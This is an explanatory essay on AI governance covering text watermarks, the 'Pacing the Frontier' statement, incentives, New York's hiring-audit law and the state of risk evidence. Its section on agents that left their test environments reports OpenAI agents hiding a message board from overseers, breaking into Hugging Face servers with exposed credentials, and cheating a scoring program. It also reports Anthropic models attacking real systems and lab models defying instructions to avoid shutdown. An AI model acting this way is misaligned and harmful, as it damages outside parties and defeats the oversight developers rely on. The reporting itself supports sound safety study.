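Text is the hardest case, and a simplified scheme shows why. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. Let a secret key divide the tokens at each step into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and let the model lean slightly towards the favoured ones. In ordinary text about half the tokens will be favoured by chance. A detector that has the key counts them. If a text has T tokens and a share p of them are favoured, the count lies

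(2p − 1) × √T

standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Say the lean raises p to 65%. A text of 200 tokens then scores 4.2, and fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would score as high by luck. A text of 50 tokens scores 2.1, which about one ordinary text in fifty would reach. That is far too many for a teacher who wants to accuse a student of cheating. Rewording half of the longer text also lowers its score to 2.1, because favoured tokens in the reworded half fall back to chance. The developer could rescue the short text by leaning harder, but 80% of its tokens would have to be favoured, and the model would often have to pass over the best word.

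A similar trade-off came up when Anthropic announced a watermark for the text of its future Claude models. Critics said that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on labelling. She said that quality suffers only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, a threshold the drafters had discussed with major providers.

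Images and audio leave more room to hide a signal, so Reuel and colleagues rate their watermarks as more effective than those in text. But a forger may be able to imitate a watermark and attribute a text to a model that didn't write it. Developers can also attach a signed record of origin to a file, but anyone can remove it. It is unclear how a detector should treat a genuine photograph that someone has retouched with an AI tool. Software for detecting unmarked AI content has not always performed well in independent tests, and detection gets harder as models improve. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues called the detection requirements in Article 50 "currently unrealizable".

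The Commission had meanwhile paid for expert studies of the available techniques. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see preparatory work for EU code of practice*, reported that the experts' preliminary finding was that no single technique met the legal requirements, and that they advised combining several. A March 2026 draft of the code suggested both metadata and watermarks, according to Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The final version, a voluntary code written by independent experts, followed in June. Several other large developers are introducing their own watermarks.

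Within about a year, major developers began working to meet a requirement that specialists had called unachievable. This is partly because the Act requires robustness only as far as is feasible, so a company may be able to comply with a watermark that a determined forger can remove. A gap remains between the law and the available techniques, but it no longer stops the law from working in ordinary cases. The rule also seems to have brought the tool into use sooner. Leading companies had largely decided for themselves how to label content, and Anthropic adopted its text watermark to comply. This counts against the idea that governments should wait until a technique exists before requiring it.

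The rule's effect depends on whom it is meant to stop. It will help a reader who wonders whether an ordinary web page came from a chatbot, but the organisers of a disinformation campaign can reword their texts or use a model without a watermark. Bucknall raised the more basic question of what a watermark on text is for when people can so easily reword it, and better engineering would not answer that. Even measuring compliance takes interpretation. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) measured how image generators mark and label their output, but it also had to clarify how the Act applies to different ways of offering such a system.

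### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the claim that tools are missing gained much more prominent backers. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 names by 2 August. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

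The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. He reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Support was much higher among the best-known researchers.

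The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts say the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. This arrangement would probably need a way to check how companies use their computing power.

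These people are well placed to know what their employers can and cannot prove to a rival. They also have a stake in saying that tools are missing, because a company gives up less by asking for new tools than by accepting limits that regulators could enforce with existing ones. OpenAI, for instance, also signed a letter that month that Willison reads as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open-weight models. Amodei is harder to accuse of stalling. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei published an essay in September urging companies to slow down, and that other major developers backed it.

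### Whether the missing piece is feedback

In August 2026 some people in AI safety went further than the statement. They argued that a lack of knowledge about risks could not be what limits governance, because the signatories had asked for tools rather than more research into the risks. They said the tools are missing because legislators and technical researchers have no direct way to influence each other. Think tanks and advocacy groups tell policymakers about risks and possible rules, but hardly anyone tells researchers which techniques a future law would need. The EU's AI Office does pursue technical research for governance, but it does so to carry out the existing AI Act.

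The text of the statement does not support the claim about knowledge. Its signatories say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up AI progress, which is a large gap in risk knowledge. They also had good reason to leave out the state of the evidence. As Mowshowitz explains, the wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, and even if they thought the evidence did not yet justify slowing down. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start with more transparency, because the public and policymakers cannot make decisions without information. A signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

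People who disagree about the risks could all sign a request for tools. Their request is therefore good evidence that the tools for a coordinated slowdown are missing, but almost no evidence about whether risk knowledge is sufficient. It also concerns only one kind of governance, and a regulator who wants to reduce AI-assisted fraud may face a different shortage. Those who blame incentives can cite the same text, since the signatories say that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes that point in its headline.

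The claim about feedback is more plausible, but the evidence offered for it is thin. The evidence comes from about ninety informal conversations with professionals, many of whom were moving from technical safety work into governance because they found the technical problems intractable. These career changes are weak evidence about whether legislators and researchers understand each other.

Watermarking is a better test, and it supports the claim only in part. The requirement came before the technique, but the Commission's studies and the drafters' talks with companies were the kind of exchange that is supposedly missing. That exchange led to a usable rule two years after governments had approved the Act, but not to a text watermark that survives thorough rewording. Closer contact can help drafters fit a rule to existing techniques and help researchers choose what to work on, but it cannot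 guarantee that the research will succeed.

Bucknall illustrates such an exchange with thresholds on computing power. Technical experts propose several ways of counting the computation that goes into a model, each of which would bring a different set of models under the rule. Policymakers look at the results, realise they want to cover only a handful of models, and ask the experts to revise the method. Bucknall finds this hard to organise, but he sees progress in government AI safety institutes, the EU's codes of practice and California's expert group. Feedback therefore looks late and patchy, which is a smaller problem than having none.

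### Objections to putting tools first

Some of the missing tools may be impossible to build. Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools in their catalogue as "hypothetical and speculative" and make no claim about whether anyone can develop them. In 2021, for example, researchers proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had done the computation needed to train a model, based on the random steps that occur during training. Others then showed how to forge such proofs with little computation. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system cannot respond in certain ways, has helped engineers study neural networks that keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, but many of its methods quickly become too complex to use on models of today's size. More funding for a tool that regulators need will not improve governance if nobody can build it.

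Supporters can reply that a tool can be useful without defeating every adversary, as watermarks suggest, and that only research will show which tools are possible. Some items in the catalogue, such as deciding what developers should report about an incident, may also need agreement more than invention. The reply works well for tools that honest developers would use, but less well for tools meant to catch cheats, because a check that a cheat can pass may be worse than none. Reuel and colleagues similarly warn that safety evaluations before release, at their current quality, could create a false sense of security.

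Others worry that technical work will crowd out political choice. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, should decide how fast frontier AI advances. Even with a way to verify a slowdown, people would still have to decide whether to have one. Some tools would also create powers that someone has to control. For example, hardware that reports large training runs to a regulator might let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

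Reuel and her co-authors accept this in both papers, and reject the idea that technical fixes can settle questions of value. Those who think the tools are missing can also answer that the lack of a tool limits political choice. If nobody can check whether companies or countries have slowed down, an assembly that votes for a slowdown may not get one. The available tools also influence what governments regulate. Legislators probably chose training computation as a sign of danger partly because developers can measure it.

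The strongest objection to a tools-only diagnosis is that regulators need risk knowledge to decide what the tools should restrict. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the statement, tentatively proposes ways to carry it out within the United States. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified level of capability. Choosing that level takes risk knowledge, as does choosing the threshold in the biological-weapon rule. If regulators choose the wrong capability, even a perfectly verified slowdown would delay harmless research while dangerous work continued. People with different views of the risk will also want different tools. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the statement for mentioning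 security measures, which he thinks would be useless against such a system.

Some tools depend less on a particular view of the danger. A way to confirm that a company released the same model it tested would help a regulator whether the worry was biological weapons or fraud. Access for outside researchers would help establish which risks are real. A government unsure about the risks therefore has good reason to begin with these tools.

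Records of how people use AI systems would be especially informative, but the main obstacle to studying them may not be technical. In medicine, the OpenSAFELY platform already lets researchers analyse patients' records without seeing the raw data, and it makes the researchers' activity transparent. Reuel and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had made its records of user interactions widely available, even in a form that protected privacy.

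## The case that incentives and institutions are the limit

People who blame incentives and institutions would call the secrecy around user records typical. They accept that much about AI is unknown and that many tools are poor, but they think current knowledge and tools are good enough for a first set of rules, such as duties to report serious incidents, publish test results and let outsiders check them. They argue that such rules are weak or missing because companies gain by avoiding them and governments are unable or unwilling to impose them.

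### Obstacles that science would not remove

Bengio and colleagues describe ten obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI and sort them into four groups.

| Group | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Training objectives capture only part of what developers intend; researchers cannot reliably explain a model's outputs; tests before release do not reliably predict real use |
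| Unequal information | Developers often keep their training data secret; high costs and limited access stop outsiders from repeating or scrutinising their work |
| Market failures | Competition penalises caution; existing liability law may not suit AI |
| Institutions and coordination | AI changes faster than law; many products depend on the same few models; harms cross borders |

Only three of the ten are scientific, and better science would leave most of the other seven in place. The count doesn't show how important each one is, since one unreliable test may do more damage than several coordination problems.

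Developers have some good reasons to keep training data secret, including protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models. Secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work, and it deprives regulators of useful information. Researchers have found that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an outsider who does not know what went into a model cannot tell whether its developer filtered the data.

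In many sciences a sceptic could repeat the experiment, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they offer to the public.

Much of the harm from a harmful product falls on people who never bought it. If someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, the victim suffers most of the harm. A court could make the company pay, but the victim might first have to trace the harm to a particular design choice without seeing the company's records. The model's developer, the maker of the application and the user may also blame one another.

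### Why caution can lose

Competition can discourage caution even among companies that fully understand the risks. Suppose two developers can each test a new model for six months or release it at once. Suppose also that each gains 3 points if both test and 1 if both rush, but if only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains 1 more point by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with 1 point instead of 3.

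A regulator can change the outcome with a fine. If it catches a share d of violations and charges F for each, testing pays when

d × F > G

where G is what a developer gains by breaking the rule, here 1. The share d may be low because nobody has a technique for catching violations, which is a missing tool. It may also be low because a regulator has a technique and doesn't use it, which is a failure of the institution.

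Axios described both companies and countries as facing a prisoner's dilemma in July 2026, when employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials. But American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The US government also has a financial reason to hesitate, because roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

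The two-developer model is too pessimistic in one respect, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can lose customers after an accident. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence that a company would slow down before an incident, when only its competitors would benefit.

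### Laws that arrive late

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three main proposals in the US Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. Trahan's revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so they would not have applied until mid-2028 even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026.

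Legislators may hesitate because they don't know which rule would help, so slow legislation is not by itself evidence that institutions are the limit. The differences between these bills suggest some such doubt. But all three would set up evaluations and a regulator, so their sponsors evidently don't think the country must wait for better tests before passing a law.

In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the leading companies to negotiate a common pace of development immediately. The five legislators, who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California, still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Their proposal would use an agreement to get competitors out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires independent verification,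 so even a remedy for bad incentives can depend on a missing tool.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies have made rules for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. That December, 17 Chinese companies published their own pledges. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

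These frameworks are mostly conditional promises. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, for example, the developer will add security measures and monitor the model's use. Under Meta's framework, the company must not release a model that reaches its "high" risk level and must stop development of one that reaches "critical". Other companies set different levels and test at different intervals.

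Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on the real-world effect of such practices is limited, and that without incident reporting and monitoring it is difficult to tell how consistently companies apply them. When a developer decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, no established procedure lets anyone else confirm that judgement before release.

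The extra safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025 are evidence that a promise can affect a release. But both companies still released their models, so these cases are little evidence of whether a company would keep a promise that required giving up a whole product. Bengio and colleagues don't report how often companies keep their commitments, and because outsiders check so little, any such figure would depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

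Voluntary commitments can also be more attractive when a law backs them. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them comply with the binding AI Act.

### A hiring law with an audit method

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of the argument about institutions because the city had a rule and a simple way to check compliance. The city adopted the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tools. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

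The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

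The 2024 study *Null Compliance* describes the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

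The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. A company with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so practice may differ in other kinds of work.

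The exemption was partly a political choice. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the law initially covered most automated hiring tools and that its scope changed late in drafting.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. This does not prove that employers suppressed bad results, but they had a reason to, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination.

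An employer could have a strong financial reason to hide a bad audit. At the top rate, the fine for one violation that lasts a full year is $547,500. If publishing a bad rating added a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, both hypothetical figures, the expected cost would be $100,000. An employer that cares only about money would then hide the audit unless the city caught and fully fined at least about 18% of employers that hid theirs.

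### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and did not search systematically for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

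Mayuga (2025), who heads the department, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Since the hotline misdirected most of the test calls, the lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the quality of the audits or the auditors' independence. Both reviews applied the same law, so the gap probably reflects how carefully each office looked. DLA Piper reports that the department judged these cases without using its workbook for such investigations or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Neither review covered employers that had published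 nothing.

Mayuga explained that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department again cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that the department has this authority but rarely uses it.

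New York is strong evidence that a rule and a workable test can achieve little without a capable agency. Shortages of tools and knowledge also played a part. A clear standard for a good audit might have prevented some of the 17 potential violations, and nobody knows how many employers use the tools the rule covers.

The lesson applies only partly to frontier AI. Regulators know who the few leading developers are, so those companies would find it harder to escape notice than an employer using hiring software. But they are far richer than most employers, and testing whether a model can help make a weapon is much harder than dividing one selection rate by another. There is no obvious reason to expect a government that handled the simpler test badly to do better with this one.

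### Ratings of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, which seems at first to contradict the view that institutions are the main problem. The assessment used 22 indicators in six areas. A rating in the top two of five tiers means a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Selected indicators show the pattern.

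| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Red teaming (deliberate searches for flaws) and safety auditing | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth |

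The 130 specific items behind the indicators give reason to doubt that these figures confirm the case for better tools. The items on institutions include a national AI strategy, ethical standards, a coordinating body and membership of an international standards committee. They even include legislation that is not yet in force or creates no legal obligations. One indicator is supposed to cover a government's willingness to govern, but a country could do well on all its items, such as budgets, training for civil servants and registers of the government's own AI systems, without ever restricting a large company.

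Many of the weakest indicators, however, depend on legal powers. The score for control over deployment was based on licensing, safeguards required by law, powers to suspend a system and cases in which a regulator had used them. The score for incident reporting was based on an official channel, a legal duty to report and evidence that officials had handled specific incidents. A parliament could create most of these without new technology, although a licensing authority would still need tests. The low scores are therefore at least as consistent with weak political will as with missing tools.

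The assessment's method also limits the conclusions it supports. The authors assigned the ratings themselves and chose countries partly because enough public information was available. With 24 countries, changing one rating moves a result by about four percentage points. The assessment also covers the actions of companies, so red-team results that a developer publishes can count in a country's favour even if its government could not run the same test. New York would have looked good in a survey of public documents because it had a law, fines, a complaints hotline and a workbook for investigators.

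High-income countries scored better overall, as one would expect if money and expertise were scarce. But Egypt, Ethiopia and India, the three poorest countries in the sample, scored about as well as the upper-middle-income group. Three countries are too few to show much, though their scores are a reason to doubt that income explains everything.

### Cause or excuse

A government that says it cannot act because it lacks the tools may be right, and may also welcome the excuse. The EU postponed deadlines in its AI Act while technical standards were unfinished, and the delay alone fits either explanation. Missing tools can also weaken political will, since few officials want responsibility for a rule they cannot enforce.

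How governments use the tools they have is better evidence of what limits AI governance than what they say about the tools they lack. New York's unused workbook suggests that missing tools are not the main problem there. The scarcity of incident reporting in the 24 countries suggests the same, because a basic reporting duty requires little more than a form and an office to read it. Neither example shows that governments would ignore a reliable test for dangerous capabilities if they had one.

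A government or company that sincerely wants a missing tool should be willing to pay for it and to specify, before it exists, what it would have to do. Once the tool is available, those who asked for it should accept the rule it makes possible. If they raise a new objection instead, the missing tool was probably not what held them back. This test works only if they commit in advance, because technical problems are easy to find afterwards.

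Comparing rules within one country would help too. If governments pass and enforce easy-to-check rules much more often than hard-to-check ones, tools matter a great deal. If both kinds stall whenever a powerful industry objects, incentives are the better explanation. Comparing countries is less reliable, because rich ones tend to have both better laboratories and better-funded agencies.

New York may soon provide a comparison over time. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though the firm defends companies against investigations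 and so has some interest in predicting more of them. If the department starts to find violations under the same law and with the same audit method, resources and leadership were probably the limit. If employers continue to avoid audits by declaring that the law doesn't cover their software, more inspectors will not be enough, and the city council will have to change the law.

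## How much is known about each risk

In July 2026, the United Nations released the first, preliminary report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The panel was more cautious, and closed its report with a list of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including biological weapons, jobs and the effectiveness of existing AI rules (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

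Guterres and the panel can both be right, because people can know more or less about a risk. They may know only that a harm is possible, or they may also know that it has happened, or have measured how often it happens and how much damage it does. A usable estimate of how likely the harm is in future is the hardest to get. All five risks in the table are possible, but by December 2026 the evidence on them differed a great deal.

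| Risk | Has it happened? | Has anyone measured its frequency and severity? | Can anyone estimate its future probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake images | Yes | For some kinds of fake image, but hardly for fraud | Not reliably |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | AI's skill, but not the resulting damage | Not reliably |
| Biological weapons | The UN panel cites no attack that used AI | Only AI's help with harmless stand-in tasks | No |
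| Loss of control | In a limited form, since mid-2026 | Only in one company's test records | No |
| Lost jobs | Disputed | Yes, with results that seem to conflict | Economic forecasts differ widely |

The two main surveys of this evidence are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report several times. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent surveys would be.

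### Fraud and fake images

In February Bengio and colleagues considered AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they were. By July the UN panel could give figures for some kinds of image, including an estimate that pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been turned into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025.

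The first figure estimates the number of victims. The second counts the files one charity examined, so it would rise if the charity hired more analysts, and it does not measure how many files exist. The panel gives no comparable figure for fraud, which is harder to count because victims rarely know whether a person or a program wrote the message.

Evidence on elections has a similar gap. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. In a laboratory experiment, a chatbot optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Nobody can estimate from these results how many votes deepfakes have changed.

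### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The February evidence on cyberattacks came largely from AI companies, whose security analysts had found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted access to it. According to the UN panel, advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software that automated tests had missed despite running the faulty code five million times. The best success rate on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known flaw in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

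AI's skill at hacking is fairly well measured, but the harm it causes is not. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models. The fixes made Firefox safer, but an attacker with the same model could have exploited the same flaws. The damage depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly users install the fixes. The panel does not estimate how many attacks succeeded because of AI or what they cost.

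Tests provide even less evidence about biological weapons. A model can break into real software during a test, which demonstrates the dangerous act directly, but answering questions about viruses doesn't show that the model could help someone grow one. The panel writes that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic, are still poorly understood. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests were responding to a possible harm they had not measured.

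### Jobs

Statisticians have measured employment more thoroughly than any other subject in the table, but they disagree about whether AI has reduced it. The UN panel cites two 2025 studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark.

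The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be so, but the two studies' results could also be compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that young people in exposed jobs make up 8% of a workforce. If 15% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by 1.2%, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. Both studies also predate the most capable AI agents.

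Companies' statements are poor evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because some blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Most of the data also come from rich countries, and the panel warns that policies based on these data may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Loss of control means AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction. When the UN panel reported on 1 July 2026, its clearest evidence came from laboratories, where models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also mentioned growing evidence that agents violate their instructions. By then, OpenAI's agents had been getting round restrictions for weeks without the public knowing.

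OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June OpenAI trained several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other, but the agents could reach a shared store of software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet. Other agents found such notes and began to use the store as a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents were doing. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

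One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Of these, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. By 8 July, agents stuck on the unsolved tasks had rebuilt the message board, where those tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed. The agents soon began looking for answers on outside websites. They found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, then used previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers.

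Most agents already had the hidden string. According to their written reasoning, they kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's analysts counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were responsible. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after a different agent posted "GO".

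The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they did not have to force their way out. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attacks after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

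Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both disclosed further incidents in early August. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malware.

### What the escapes established

The incidents showed that current AI agents can find unknown flaws, work together and break into outside companies without a person directing them to. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and by July agents were sustaining an attack for days. But OpenAI could still stop the agents and quarantine the main model, so the incidents are not evidence that AI can permanently escape human control.

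It is much less clear how often such escapes happen. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many test environments had an open connection by mistake. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That result is reassuring for ordinary users, though OpenAI designed the evaluation itself after the incident.

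The causes are also hard to classify. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which developers fail to make a model behave as they intend. Anthropic's explanation is that its models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. That explanation fits Mythos 5 less well. Early in its run, the model reasoned that uploading the program would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that the model's conduct fell short of ideal, whatever it believed.

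Outsiders have examined only part of the OpenAI incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

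OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI for information about the first notes in May and the days before 19 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### Why developers seldom estimate probabilities

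Risk assessment usually begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how a harm would happen. For a biological weapon, someone has to decide to make one, acquire the knowledge, obtain the materials, produce the agent and release it. In principle, an assessor could estimate the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and multiply the five together.

Small uncertainties grow quickly in such a calculation. Suppose each of the five estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about

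3^√5 ≈ 12

in either direction. An estimate of one in 10,000 could then mean anything from about one in 850 to one in 117,000. If all five errors went the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 243.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. European and American guidance for certifying large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep serious damage to a reactor's core below one case per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers in these industries have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and engines fail, and know a good deal about how one failure leads to another.

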